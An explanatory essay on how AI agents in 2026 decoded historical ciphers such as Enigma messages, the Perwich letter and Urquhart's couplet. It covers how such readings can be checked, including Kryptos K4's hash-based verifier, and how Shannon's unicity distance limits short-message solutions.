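# Checking AI solutions to historical ciphers, and what many parallel attempts can and cannot show

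## Historical ciphers, AI agents and what counts as a solution

A historical cipher is a document in secret writing from before the age of modern computers. Archives across Europe hold such documents among diplomatic correspondence, private letters, intelligence reports and the papers of secret societies. The recipient often wrote the solution above the signs, so historians can read it there. If nobody wrote down the solution and no copy of the key survives, a letter can remain unread for centuries. In 2026 general-purpose AI systems began to decipher many of these unread documents, often for users who knew little about codebreaking.

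The original message is the plaintext, and the disguised version is the ciphertext. The method is the general rule for disguising the message, and the key is the secret setting that the method needs. For example, if the method replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, the key is that number. LETTER becomes OHWWHU with the key 3 and QJYYJW with the key 5. Anyone who has the method and key can reverse the steps, but someone who has only the ciphertext must work out both. The plaintext they propose is called a reading, whether it is right or wrong.

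### The common families

Simple substitution swaps each letter for one fixed sign. Shift ciphers, such as the shift by three, are a special case with only 25 useful keys, while a freely scrambled alphabet allows about 4 × 10²⁶. Solvers do not need to try them all, because the cipher preserves patterns in the language. The double T of LETTER becomes a double W in OHWWHU, and the most common sign in a long English text probably stands for E. The Prince of Condé, who led an army of émigrés against the French Revolution, used a cipher of this kind with the future Louis XVIII. This example comes from Cryptiana (2026), the website of the Japanese patent engineer Satoshi Tomokiyo.

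Homophonic substitution blurs the pattern by giving a letter several signs, called homophones, and letting the writer choose freely among them. If E may be 17 or 52 and T may be 08 or 63, LETTER can become 41 17 63 08 52 30, with no number repeated. Some users resisted the extra work. In 1646 Alexander von Greiffenklau, the Emperor's resident in Constantinople, had an old cipher with one sign per letter and tried to put off switching to a new one with homophones. He wrote that the change would cause him "irreparable confusion and hindrance".

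A transposition cipher keeps the letters of a message and changes their order. In columnar transposition, the writer fills a grid row by row, then copies it out column by column in the order set by the key. LETTER in two rows of three gives the columns LT, EE and TR. If the key puts the third column first, followed by the first and second, the ciphertext is TRLTEE. William Perwich sent a letter in columnar transposition from the court of Louis XIV on 9 April 1670, and codebreakers read it only in September 2025.

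A book cipher replaces letters or words with numbers that give their locations in a printed text. The key is the book, often a particular edition. Frederick Haldimand, the British governor in Quebec, and Sir Henry Clinton, the commander-in-chief in New York, shared such a cipher between 1778 and 1782, as Tomokiyo recounts in an April 2026 post on Cryptiana.

The diplomatic code has signs for whole words and syllables as well as for single letters. Greiffenklau's predecessor in Constantinople, Johann Rudolf Schmidt, could write "Konstantinopel" as 64 22 27 166 22 168 104 127 20. On Tomokiyo's interpretation, 64 stands for "Ko", 22 for "n", 166 for "ta" and so on, so nine numbers encode fourteen letters. The word "und" had its own number, 258. Such codes are hard to solve because a key may have hundreds of entries, and if a number occurs only once in a letter, a solver can work out its meaning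 only from context or from another document.

### What an AI agent does with a cipher

Codebreakers usually work on a manuscript in two stages, first transcribing its signs into machine-readable letters or numbers and then trying to decipher the result. Transcription errors carry through to the final text, as Oliveros-Blanco, Kang and colleagues point out in the *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology* (2026). To avoid this, they tried a model that goes straight from image to plaintext on the Copiale cipher, an eighteenth-century German manuscript. In *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* (2026), Antal, Pavuk and Zajac kept the two stages separate when they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 enciphered postcards, mostly in simple substitution.

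An AI agent can take on both stages and the research around them. An agent is a language model running in a software loop, in which the model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. The commands may open an image, search the web, or run a program the model has just written. An attempt is one run on one puzzle, from the prompt until the agent proposes a reading or gives up. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in one such run, both transcribed and deciphered a blurry scan of an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, jobs normally done by different specialists.

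The fullest account of an agent at work concerns a newer cipher, Enigma. The German wartime Enigma machine changed its substitution alphabet at every letter, so the key is the arrangement of rotors and plugs at the start of the message. Crypto Cellar Research, a website on the history of codebreaking, publishes Enigma messages that nobody has yet read. A user asked GPT-6 Astra only whether it could break any of them. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the site's report of what followed in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*. The agent went through the unread messages, picked no. 172 as the most promising, and soon suspected that its plaintext might be related to that of no. 173. After trying many approaches, it settled on a crib, which is text that a solver supposes appears somewhere in the plaintext. The crib was the place name Rosenow, twice in a row. The agent then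 wrote an Enigma simulator in Python and C++ and a software version of the Bombe, the wartime machine that searched for settings consistent with a crib. The search found the key, which the agent used to decrypt the message.

The agent had cited two files of the German Federal Archives by their correct references, although those files are not on the website. Frode Weierud of Crypto Cellar Research, who did not have the complete logs, could not say where the agent had found them. In a comment under Schneier's post, he doubted that they had mattered to the break. He is probably right, since the crib and the search are enough to explain it. But an agent with a web connection may look up an answer or work it out, and without the logs an outsider cannot always tell which it did. Weierud also reported a second success, on 20 September 2026, when someone using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read a 63-letter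 Enigma message from July 1941. The crib this time was a frequent signature.

### The solutions of autumn 2026

Tomokiyo maintains a list of unsolved historical ciphers on Cryptiana, and amateurs and scholars send him their results. Early in 2026, entries came off the list one at a time, through lucky archival finds or specialist software. A paragraph in a 1574 letter from Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark, may have been too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov solved it after finding a 1578 letter with the decipherment in its margin. In April, Tomokiyo asked readers to match three unread letters to and from the Emperor Charles V against keys that a scholar had already reconstructed. George Lasry, one of the field's leading codebreakers, replied within a week with solutions from his own solving program.

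General-purpose AI played little part in this. In February Tomokiyo posted a puzzle from a television series, a long number whose prime factors have the exponents 5, 14, 9, 7, 13 and 1, which spell ENIGMA when read as positions in the alphabet. He said that AI had failed to solve it. The *Proceedings* published in June contained eleven papers on AI in historical cryptology, but the editors counted only a few papers on unsolved cryptograms.

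By October the situation was very different. *AI cracks centuries-old ciphers in historical archives* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, cites Tomokiyo as saying that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. AFP reported "dozens" of new solutions and credited them to the public release of strong generalist models, chiefly GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's best. Carter Church, the engineer behind the Napoleon reading, told AFP that he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, and he asked Tomokiyo to verify his result. Tomokiyo, who had received a message from another codebreaker saying "I feel useless," called 2026 a turning point and admitted to mixed feelings about it.

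AFP gave no exact count, and a list like this is an unreliable basis for one. One of the three Charles V letters that Tomokiyo presented as unsolved in April already had a solution on his own site. Lasry had supplied it in 2023, and Tomokiyo had forgotten it. Some of the solved entries had remained unsolved because nobody had seriously tried them. Church said that historians "have more important problems to solve" and that ciphers like his often get no attention.

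Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data to help an AI system solve them. His older posts illustrate the problem. He thought a 1657 letter from the French minister Le Tellier might be too short to analyze. John Armstrong's 1808 dispatch from Paris to James Madison used a different code from his other letters, so the key that scholars had reconstructed from those letters did not work on it.

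The users' choice of targets also affects the results. Geby Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, told Anthropic's model to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers, and steered it away from the hardest ones. The historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, lists the features of a historical problem that suits these models: experts have already identified it, the data are online, and custom code helps. The feature he ranks highest is that someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. If users choose targets this way, the successes will lean towards ciphers whose solutions are easy to confirm, and how often they occur is a poor guide to how agents would do on other ciphers.

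### Three claims in the word "solved"

Someone who says a cipher is solved may mean that the plaintext is right, that the method is known, or that the document is genuine. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others.

A plaintext is right only if the writer enciphered those words and no others. The best-known unsolved ciphers have attracted many readings that contradict one another, so a proposer's confidence is weak evidence. Even a plaintext that makes sense may not be the full solution. Blaise de Vigenère, the sixteenth-century French writer on ciphers, described a system that packs two plaintexts into one ciphertext, so a solver could recover one sensible text and miss the other. Cautious solvers acknowledge what they have not established. Palma and Helm, in the HistoCrypt 2026 *Proceedings*, ran an automatic solver on the puzzling text of Santa Maria La Nova, a church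 in Naples, and used a language model to divide the unspaced output into words. The result looks like a medieval Czech prayer. They call it a candidate reading and say that a definitive solution needs people who know Czech well.

People can find a plaintext without learning how it was enciphered. In 2020 Tomokiyo published a Venetian ambassador's letter of 1552 alongside its decryption, but could not say which sign stood for what. He worked out the correspondence only in October 2025. For a long while he took one sign to mean "in", which suited both "Dom-in-o" and "in Italiano", but near the end he found that it meant "no", as in "Domi-no" and "Italia-no". A more famous case is Kryptos, the sculpture at the CIA's headquarters. Scientific American's *How the World's Most Famous Code Was Cracked* recounts how two journalists found the text of its last unsolved passage in the Smithsonian archives,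 but the method stayed secret.

The reverse also happens. In February 2026 Tomokiyo set a challenge in a running key cipher, which combines the message letter by letter with a second passage of ordinary prose. Everyone knew the method from the start. Within a week Matthew Brown had recovered well over the twenty consecutive words the challenge required, and he thought he could recover the rest with enough time. It was fair to call the cipher solved by the terms of the challenge, though most of the plaintext may still have been missing.

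Historians and librarians are better placed than codebreakers to judge whether the document is genuine. Jaff's target, a cipher by the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart, supposedly appears at the end of a 1653 book, but Jaff cites an 1834 edition. A commenter on Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) quoted an unsourced Wikipedia passage according to which the British Library's copy of the 1653 book does not contain the cipher. If someone else added it later, the deciphered words could still be exactly what that person enciphered, but we would learn nothing about Urquhart from them.

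### Two uses of many attempts

"What AI mostly brings is persistence," Church told AFP. An agent that fails can start again immediately, and a user who can pay for them can run a hundred attempts in parallel. People use these attempts in two ways that are easy to confuse.

One way to use many attempts is to treat their readings as candidates and choose among them with an outside check. A check is any procedure for accepting or rejecting a reading without relying on the agent that proposed it. For example, a program can re-encipher the reading and compare the result with the ciphertext, or an archivist can look for the same events in another source. Each reading is checked separately. Jaff had spent months trying to get various models to solve an important cipher, and counted none of their efforts because none produced a verified solution. In the Enigma case, the agent's abandoned approaches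 likewise played no part in the argument for the final key, which was that the key turned the ciphertext into German.

In the other use, the attempts are the evidence. A user runs a model a hundred times, gets the same reading sixty times, and cites that count as the reason to believe it. The usual form is the majority vote, which selects the answer that the most attempts return. Failures can also serve as evidence, as when someone reports that five hundred attempts found nothing and infers that the cipher contains no message. Here a reading's support comes entirely from the results of the other attempts, so deleting their records would delete the evidence.

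The Perwich case includes both kinds of evidence. Ruth Selman published the letter as a challenge in August 2025, and on a Monday in late September she found two solutions in her inbox, one from Brown and one from Lasry, Norbert Biermann and Tomokiyo, who had worked together. Brown also sent his solution to Tomokiyo on 28 September, according to Cryptiana (2025). In the account reproduced in Languagehat's *Perwich Letter Deciphered*, Selman gives two reasons for accepting the solutions. They made sense as a columnar transposition, and they contained court gossip that the Venetian ambassador had reported on the same day. These are outside checks, which she could have applied even if only one solution had arrived. The other kind of evidence is that two parties deciphered the letter separately.

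## Deciding in advance what would confirm an answer

Selman could judge the Perwich solutions because she had something to test them against. For many ciphers there is less to test against, and it makes sense to find out how much before setting an agent to work. There are four possibilities. The first is a sealed answer, where someone holds the true plaintext, or a computer system stores it in locked form, so that solvers can test their readings against it. The second is that nobody has the plaintext, but an archive holds a key or another document that bears on the message. In the third, solvers have only the message's own structure, and must argue that their key makes more sense of it than luck could. In the fourth, even that argument is unavailable, because the message is too short, or the method too uncertain, to exclude rival readings.

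It is best to decide, before the first attempt, what would confirm an answer. Once people have a reading, they look for facts that fit it, and the history of any royal court will supply some. A user who has written down which document would count, and what it would have to match, cannot quietly lower the standard later. The user also needs to know how often the check accepts wrong readings in order to decide how many attempts to run. If it almost never does, thousands of attempts do no harm. If it accepts one in fifty, about six of every three hundred wrong readings will pass as solutions.

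### A sealed answer: Kryptos K4

K4 is the last unsolved passage of Kryptos, the copper sculpture that the artist Jim Sanborn installed at the CIA's headquarters in 1990. Codebreakers read the other three passages in the 1990s. According to Scientific American, Sanborn enciphered the first two with a Vigenère cipher, in which the shift changes from letter to letter. K4 has only 97 letters, and nobody has publicly shown how he enciphered it. Over the years he disclosed that the plaintext contains BERLIN CLOCK and EAST NORTHEAST, which account for 24 of the 97 letters. Those clues are a poor check on a proposed solution, because anyone can compose a reading around them.

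For decades the real check was to send a reading to Sanborn, who compared each one with the plaintext and rejected them all. Then chatbots made it easy to produce a confident answer. Boing Boing's *CIA Kryptos sculptor disgusted by flood of wrong AI solutions* (2025) quotes him telling one solver, "AI lies, and does not have enough info." Cryptiana, relaying press reports, reports tens of thousands of claimed solutions and says that Sanborn began charging $50 each to reduce their number. He had also received unwanted visitors and death threats, and had fitted his house with panic buttons and cameras, by the time he decided at 79 to auction the secret.

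On 3 September 2025, before the sale, the journalists Jarett Kobek and Richard Byrne emailed Sanborn the correct text, which they had found in the Smithsonian. Scientific American's *A Solution to the CIA’s Kryptos Code Is Found after 35 Years* reports that the auction listing mentioned that the Smithsonian held Sanborn's "coding charts", so Byrne photographed the papers, and Kobek noticed taped-together scraps with the plaintext on them. Sanborn had included the scraps by mistake while he was ill with cancer. At his request the Smithsonian sealed the files for fifty years, and the journalists said they would not publish the text.

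They had the words but not the method, which was not enough for most enthusiasts. Elonka Dunin, who helps run a large Kryptos fan group, said that people who claim a solution but cannot show the method "get booed out of the room". Sanborn agreed, saying in Scientific American's *Final Clues to Mystery of CIA Kryptos Puzzle Released* that "Kryptos has not been solved". The auction went ahead on 20 November and brought in $963,000. The buyer stayed anonymous until June 2026, when Paradigm, a venture capital firm that invests mainly in cryptocurrency, came forward and opened an automatic checker.

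Paradigm wanted to test submissions without learning the answer. The system relies on a hash, a function that turns any text into a string of fixed length and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. It works as follows:

1. Sanborn typed the plaintext of K4 into a new laptop.
2. A program on the laptop computed a hash of the text, using the standard function SHA-256.
3. The laptop sent the hash to a Google cloud service, which combined it with a secret key and produced a verification tag.
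4. Paradigm wiped the laptop.
5. When someone submits a reading and pays $1, the system puts it through the same steps. If the result matches Sanborn's, the reading is correct.

The laptop had to be online to send the hash, so the arrangement kept the plaintext secret only if the program sent nothing else. According to WIRED's *Crypto Guys Bought the Answer to the CIA’s Mysterious Kryptos Sculpture* (2026), Paradigm also holds the plaintext in sealed envelopes, which it says it has not opened.

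The secret key prevents people from testing guesses on their own computers. With a bare hash, they could test billions a second for free. Because the key is in the cloud, every guess has to go through the service, and Paradigm can charge for it. Nobody could guess all 97 letters blindly at any price, so the fee matters mainly for solvers who already have most of them. Trying every combination would cost $676 with two letters in doubt and nearly $12 million with five.

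A checker of this kind suits mass attempts very well. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, so the false acceptance rate, the chance that an attempt produces a wrong reading and the checker accepts it, is practically zero. Even over a million attempts, the chance of a single false acceptance is still practically zero. The reply also reveals almost nothing, because a reading with 96 correct letters gets the same "no" as gibberish. If the checker instead returned the number of correct letters, a program could change one letter at a time, keep each change that raised the score, and recover the whole text in at most 2,425 submissions without deciphering anything. Checking a hundred attempts now costs $100, whereas Sanborn would have charged $5,000 and had to read them all.

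A match would prove that the submitter has exactly the text that Sanborn typed, but not that they deciphered it. Kobek and Byrne could pass the test for a dollar, and so could anyone who obtained their photographs. A solver with the right method could also fail. Tomokiyo thinks that Richard Bean, who has made a video about Kryptos, is probably right to suspect that K4 contains encryption errors. If so, applying the right method to the letters on the sculpture might produce a slightly different text from the one Sanborn typed. A separate test of the method may one day be possible, because Sanborn wrote a further 97-character puzzle, K5, and has said that it will become solvable once someone has solved K4. If one method deciphered both, that would be strong evidence that the method was correct.

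Solvers working on K4 cannot tell whether their tools are improving, and Paradigm suggests this is one reason the "explosion in AI-assisted attempts" had produced nothing by June. It therefore wrote ten practice puzzles in the style of Kryptos, of increasing difficulty, and offered $1,000 to the first person to solve each. The contest opened on 12 June 2026. Paradigm's *CTF Challenge* (2026) sets no entry fee and no limit on attempts. The separate official rules (Paradigm, 2026) allow AI tools and brute force but forbid breaking into the system to get an answer. Paradigm may ask a prospective winner for code or a write-up, which would help to establish the method.

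It is unclear how many of the ten puzzles people have solved, or whether an AI agent solved any of them. Entrants may appear on the public leaderboard under a username, so a winner's name may not reveal what tools they used. K4 itself seems to have remained unsolved through the autumn, when many other ciphers were solved. No news reports of a solution had appeared by early December 2026.

### A second document or a known key

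Most historical ciphers have no living author to consult. The National Archives' *Undeciphered letter from Louis XIV's France* reports that the British archive has thousands of examples of cipher in its early modern records. Archivists can instead use the decryption that the recipient wrote between the lines of some letters, or the diplomat's key, which survives for others.

The enciphered paragraph in Danzay's letter of 1574 was on Tomokiyo's list of unsolved ciphers until Ryabov found the 1578 letter with its decipherment in the margin. A solver can rebuild the key by matching the signs in the 1578 letter to the words beside them, then apply that key to the 1574 paragraph. This is a strong check because whoever wrote in the margin was not trying to solve the 1574 paragraph, so the values taken from the margin cannot have been chosen to make that paragraph make sense. The solver has some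 freedom to choose values only for signs in the 1574 paragraph that do not appear in the 1578 letter.

Sometimes the key is already in print. In September 2025 Tomokiyo published his reconstruction of a cipher that Juan Manuel, an ambassador of Charles V, had used in 1522. The next day he reported on Cryptiana that a 1527 letter from Manuel's successor, Juan Perez, which he had been listing as unsolved, used the same cipher. A borrowed key can fail, as one did with Armstrong's 1808 dispatch to Madison, so a success is evidence that the key is right.

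A document that contains no cipher can still support a reading. GPT-6 Astra read a German radio message of 1918 that warned of an English cruiser and an Allied squadron near the Crimea. *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 108-year-old unsolved WWI German code* (Tyson, 2026) reports that the logs of HMS Canterbury support this reading. A ship's log is good evidence for the movements in a message and weaker evidence for its exact wording. It is also much weaker evidence if the solver used it to guess the plaintext, and the record of the agent's run may be the only way to find that out.

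The Perwich letter looked less promising at first. According to The National Archives' *Undeciphered letter from Louis XIV's France*, it had no decryption, and the archive held keys only to Perwich's later, numerical ciphers. The solvers worked out that each line of the manuscript was one column of the original grid, with meaningless letters, called nulls, added at the end. One clue was the letter Q, which appeared eight times, six of them towards the right margin (Selman, 2025, *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years*). Removing the nulls left twenty columns of 21 letters, which can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The same order must make all 21 rows read as English, so a solver can soon detect a wrong one.

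The two solutions appear to be independent. Biermann explained the layout on 27 September 2025, and Lasry ran his solver the next day. According to Cryptiana's *Solution of William Perwich's Transposition Cipher (1/2)* (2025), the team had 90 to 95 percent of the text by then and was still polishing it when another solution arrived by email. Brown had sent it on 28 September, the day before Tomokiyo posted either result. This account comes from one of the solvers, but the two texts support it, because Brown made mistakes that someone copying the team's text would hardly have made. He wrote "king somewher upon" where the team has "kingdome wherupon", with one letter different and the words broken in different places. His text ends with people boasting "of a hall", which is "of an alliance" in the team's version.

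But both parties started from the same published material. The National Archives had suggested that Perwich might have used a scheme by Samuel Morland, a seventeenth-century inventor of ciphers. On 19 September Tomokiyo had posted a transcription and recommended studying how other writers inserted nulls. Brown and Biermann each recognized the layout from instructions to other English diplomats. If that material had been wrong, it could have misled both of them, and their agreement would not have revealed the error.

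The outside evidence supports some parts of the letter better than others. The Venetian ambassador's report supports the gossip. But Perwich also used numbers for names and places, which Selman says are impossible to crack without the key. She tentatively reads 97 as the Dutch, 96 as the minister Colbert, and both 60 and 61 as the King. Nobody can be certain how many of the individual letters were nulls. Anyone planning a search should therefore say which parts of a reading a document could confirm, because the rest may remain guesswork even if the search succeeds.

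### Only the message's own structure

If no other document turns up, the solution has to be checked against the message itself. For the Enigma message containing the place name Rosenow, the recovered key turned 82 letters into German and was also consistent with the header, where the operator had openly sent two groups of three letters, GTA and KCI. With the machine set to GTA, the key turns KCI into RWD, and the body of the message deciphers correctly from the starting position RWD. The solver's website, *MVUEH* (2026), presents the header as independent evidence. A wrong key would produce the right three letters only about once in 17,576 tries, so the match adds considerable support for the key, provided that the search did not use the header to find it.

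Urquhart's cipher, which Jaff's agent solved, has no such header. It is two lines of 32 numbers each, printed after 32 numbered paragraphs. The agent used each number to pick a word from the corresponding paragraph and took the word's first letter. Jaff calls the result "extremely self-verifying", because it is a rhyming couplet with 32 letters in each line, and its prayer for Charles II suits a committed Royalist. The rhyme and the fixed rule are better evidence than the politics, since someone inventing a reading for Urquhart would also make it Royalist.

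How much such arguments can show depends on the length of the ciphertext. Beyond a certain length, which cryptographers call the unicity distance, only one key is expected to give sensible text. For a shorter ciphertext, a sensible reading may be one of many.

### When nothing can confirm a reading

The mathematician Charles Babbage's papers include a newspaper cutting from January 1863 about a Union telegram. The telegraph operator had supposedly revealed who would command a brigade, and the newspaper printed the name as "Amjyrdkowasejow Deabxpeop". Cryptiana lists it as the only unsolved cipher in one set of twelve cuttings. The cipher has 24 letters, which may all belong to a name, and nobody knows the method. A solver who can choose any method can make the letters spell many names. An agent would probably propose one, and a hundred attempts might produce dozens, with no way to choose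 among them.

A claim that there is no message is also hard to confirm. Breen asked GPT-6 Astra about *Liber Loagaeth*, a book in an "angelic" language that the Elizabethan scholar John Dee took down from his medium, Edward Kelley. Astra concluded that the book is almost entirely nonsense syllables. It compared the repetitions in the text with Dee's diary and found that Kelley began to repeat himself more after a particular date. Breen finds this conclusion plausible, and it is probably right, since a man inventing syllables would likely tire of it. But an unknown cipher could also produce repetitions. Repeated failure to decipher the book would not prove that it has no message, though a convincing decipherment would refute the claim.

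A puzzle can move out of this group when new evidence appears, as may have happened with Danzay's short paragraph. The brigade commander puzzle could also move if the original telegram turned up. For ciphers like these, an agent may be more useful searching archives than generating readings.

### Choosing a target

Jaff told Claude Fable 5.1 to avoid ciphers that were ambiguous, already solved, or among the hardest. Jaff suspects that many historical ciphers will never have a definite answer because their creators are long dead. Avoiding ambiguous ciphers protects a user from false successes, while avoiding hard ones only saves time and money. A cipher can be hard without being ambiguous. K4, for example, has about the best check that an unsolved cipher could have, yet Jaff thought it might be "a little too hard and convoluted for current models".

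Breen thinks that his leading criterion, clear proof or disproof, is a large part of why reasoning models have advanced so much faster in mathematics than in the humanities. His criteria together leave a fairly narrow range of historical problems for these models. The possibility of disproof is more useful than the possibility of proof. Before starting, a user should be able to describe a result that would make them reject a reading. Gibberish would be such a result when testing a borrowed key, but it is hard to think of one for the brigade commander's name.

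One objection is that choosing targets this way makes agents look better than they are, and as a criticism of success rates it is correct. Jaff's success came after months of failures with other models. Fable looked over several problems and gave up on those where it made no progress before solving Urquhart's couplet in 44 minutes. That result is little evidence of how it would do on a cipher somebody else had picked. Jaff replies, in effect, that choosing was part of the achievement, because the agent noticed that this puzzle was unusually tractable. That is a real skill, but a historian who wants to read one particular letter needs a different one.

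The objection doesn't affect whether a particular reading is right. If the couplet follows from the numbers and the book, it does so no matter how many other ciphers the agent abandoned. Selection rules also don't always make the agent look better than it is. Leaving out the hardest ciphers does, but leaving out those that nobody can check may hide successes, since an agent could read a very short letter correctly and nobody would know.

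A user who wants to measure ability can choose the ciphers before the first run, note how each solution could be checked, and report the ciphers abandoned as well as those solved. Paradigm's practice puzzles meet part of this standard, because someone other than the solver chose them and each has a definite answer. But the leaderboard records only winners, so an agent could fail at a puzzle a thousand times and none of those failures would appear.

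## How long a message must be before only one reading fits

In a simple substitution cipher, the ciphertext QXV could mean THE, AND or FOR, and the three letters give no reason to prefer any of them. A 300-letter message in the same cipher has, for practical purposes, only one sensible reading. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the length at which this change happens from the number of possible keys and the predictability of ordinary language. More possible keys allow more wrong readings, while each additional letter of ciphertext eliminates most of those that remain.

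### Counting the wrong keys

Both quantities can be measured in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so a key picked from 2^H equally likely ones has H bits. A freely scrambled alphabet has 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1), which comes to 88.4 bits.

If all 26 letters were equally likely at every position, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. In long English text a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, because the letters before it give so much away: after Q, for example, U is nearly certain. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English, D. The argument then takes three steps:

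1. There are 2^(4.7n) strings of n letters, and about 2^(1.5n) of them are sensible English. The sensible share is therefore 2^(−3.2n), which for ten letters is about one in four billion.
2. A wrong key turns the ciphertext into what is, for this calculation, a random string. The chance that the string happens to be sensible is 2^(−nD).
3. There are 2^H keys, and all but one are wrong. Multiplying gives about 2^(H − nD) wrong keys that yield sensible text. Cryptographers call them spurious keys.

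The expected number of spurious keys falls to one when the message length n equals H/D, which is called the unicity distance. For simple substitution in English, the key entropy H is 88.4 bits and the redundancy D is 3.2 bits per letter, so the unicity distance is about 28 letters. Each extra letter divides the expected number of spurious keys by about nine, so it drops from about 22 million at 20 letters to about one in a trillion at 40.

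Shannon's own figure was about 27 letters. He reported that experiments put the point between 20 and 30: with 30 letters there is nearly always a unique solution, and with 20 it is usually easy to find several. He arrived at 27 from different numbers, though. He took the redundancy of English to be lower, about 2.3 bits per letter, but he also counted only the part of the key that a short message uses. A passage of 27 letters contains roughly fourteen different ones, and the rest of the scrambled alphabet has no effect on it. So the close match with 28 is partly luck. (Anyone checking his arithmetic should know that his introduction gives the logarithm of 26! to base ten as "about 20". It is about 27, as the editors of an earlier version of the paper explain on the website of the IACR, the International Association for Cryptologic Research.)

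Most historians want the words and don't care about the unused part of the key, so they may need fewer letters than the formula suggests. Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, measured the difference by counting plaintexts instead of keys. Lin took every passage of a given length from six English novels and looked for other passages with the same pattern of repeated letters, since only those could produce the same ciphertext. At 18 letters, 99.2 percent of the 2.8 million passages had no such match, though each of these still fit at least 40,320 keys, all giving the same correct text. But Lin's test assumes the solver knows that the message comes from one of six books. At 1.5 bits per letter, English has about 130 million sensible texts of 18 letters, nearly fifty times as many. Someone reading an unknown message has to consider all of them, so 18 letters is a best case.

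Other ciphers need longer messages. A homophonic cipher with 54 signs, each of which may stand for any of the 26 letters, has 26⁵⁴ keys. That is about 254 bits, which gives a unicity distance of about 79 letters. The same calculation gives around 640 letters for a code with 300 entries in random order, though Shannon meant his estimate for ciphers, not codes.

D should be lower for transposition, because a wrong column order still leaves every letter of the alphabet in its usual proportion. Shannon used about 2 bits per letter. The order of the twenty columns in Perwich's letter is 61 bits, so about 31 letters would be enough, and the message has 420 without its nulls. If the solvers had also been free to choose among eight starting places for the nulls in each line, that would have added 60 bits, or another 30 letters, and the message would still have been much longer than necessary.

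### A search over methods is part of the key

These figures assume that the solver knows the method. When the method is unknown, Shannon treated it as part of the key. A solver who can't tell whether a message uses a substitution, transposition or Vigenère cipher gives each type a probability, and the uncertainty about the type adds to H.

Trying 650,000 ways of rearranging a ciphertext and testing each for substitution adds log₂ 650,000, or about 19 bits, to the key. The message then needs about 6 more letters for only one reading to fit. The team that solved the Zodiac killer's 340-sign message in 2020 tried about that many rearrangements. A billion would add 30 bits and require between nine and ten more letters. A wide search therefore makes little difference for a long message, but it can leave a 30-letter message too short to have only one reading.

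Urquhart's couplet is far longer than it needs to be for only one reading to fit. Once the rule for picking words is fixed, there is no key left to choose, and 64 letters of English have about 205 bits of redundancy. If Jaff's agent had tried a million rules before finding one that worked, that would offset only about 20 of those bits. Seventeenth-century spelling makes 205 an overestimate, but the figure would have to be about ten times too high to change the conclusion.

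The count has to include every method that the solver tried and dropped. If an agent tests a thousand methods and reports only the one that worked, the search adds about ten bits to the count, and if a user runs many agents, the methods from all the runs count together. A method invented after studying the ciphertext is harder to count, because nobody knows how many other rules the solver would have accepted. A rough substitute is to write the rule out as a series of yes-or-no decisions and count one bit for each. By this measure, a rule that starts at the ninth sign, reverses every third line and ignores the crosses adds many more bits than a standard cipher from a seventeenth-century manual.

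### Choices at every letter

A choice that the solver makes once adds the same amount of ambiguity to a message of 50 letters as to one of 5,000. Permission to adjust the reading along the way adds much more, because its effect grows with the length of the message and directly reduces the redundancy. The table shows the effect on a simple substitution in ordinary English.

| What the solver may do | Bits it adds | Letters needed |
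|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 | 28 |
| Try 650,000 arrangements first | 19 in all | 34 |
| Pick one of four spellings for each five-letter word | 0.4 per letter | 32 |
| Shift any letter one place forward or back | 1.6 per letter | 55 |
| Choose among four letters at each sign | 2 per letter | 74 |
| Choose among ten letters at each sign | 3.3 per letter | No length is enough |

In the last row, the solver gains 3.3 bits of choice with every letter and loses only 3.2 by requiring the result to make sense, so the number of sensible readings grows with the length of the message. This solver can always find some sensible text, but finding any text they like takes the full 4.7 bits per letter, a free choice among all 26 letters. A random key as long as the message allows this, because every possible plaintext of the right length has a key that produces it.

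The running key cipher that Matthew Brown broke in February also has a key as long as the message, but the key is ordinary prose and adds only about 1.5 bits of uncertainty per letter. That leaves about 1.7 bits of redundancy per letter, so a long enough message has a unique solution.

Skipping signs weakens the evidence for a reading in two ways. A solver can choose which 5 signs to leave out of 100 in about 75 million ways, which adds 26 bits of freedom, and the 5 missing letters would have supplied another 16 bits of evidence. Together, these equal the evidence from 13 letters. With no limit on skipping, a solver doesn't need a key. Any particular letter turns up about once every 26 places in random text, so a solver can extract any hundred-letter message from about 2,600 random letters.

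Perwich did add nulls, and clerks did misspell words and drop signs, so solvers can legitimately allow for these things as long as they count the allowances.

### Short, terse and oddly spelled messages

The 3.2 bits per letter are an average for long passages of ordinary prose. Short messages have less redundancy per letter, because their first letters have little or no text before them to make them predictable. Shannon worked through a shift cipher letter by letter, using a passage picked at random from a book. It began "creas", from the middle of "increases". A shift cipher has under 5 bits of key, so at 3.2 bits per letter, two letters would be enough to solve it. But after four letters two candidates remained, the correct CREA at 37 percent and PERN at 63 percent, and it took the fifth letter to decide between them.

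Names are less predictable than prose, which is one reason to distrust readings of the brigade commander's 24 letters, or of the 13-sign cipher in which the Zodiac killer claimed to give a name. Irregular spelling also makes a text less predictable. Shannon recommended deleting the vowels before enciphering, and estimated that this would cut the redundancy to a third or a quarter of its usual value. The unicity distance for simple substitution would then be between 80 and 110 letters. No amount of ciphertext leads to a unique reading if the message has no redundancy, as with a list of random numbers. A historian with a badly spelled letter would do well to repeat the calculation with a redundancy of 2 bits, which gives 44 letters for simple substitution and 127 for the homophonic cipher with 54 signs.

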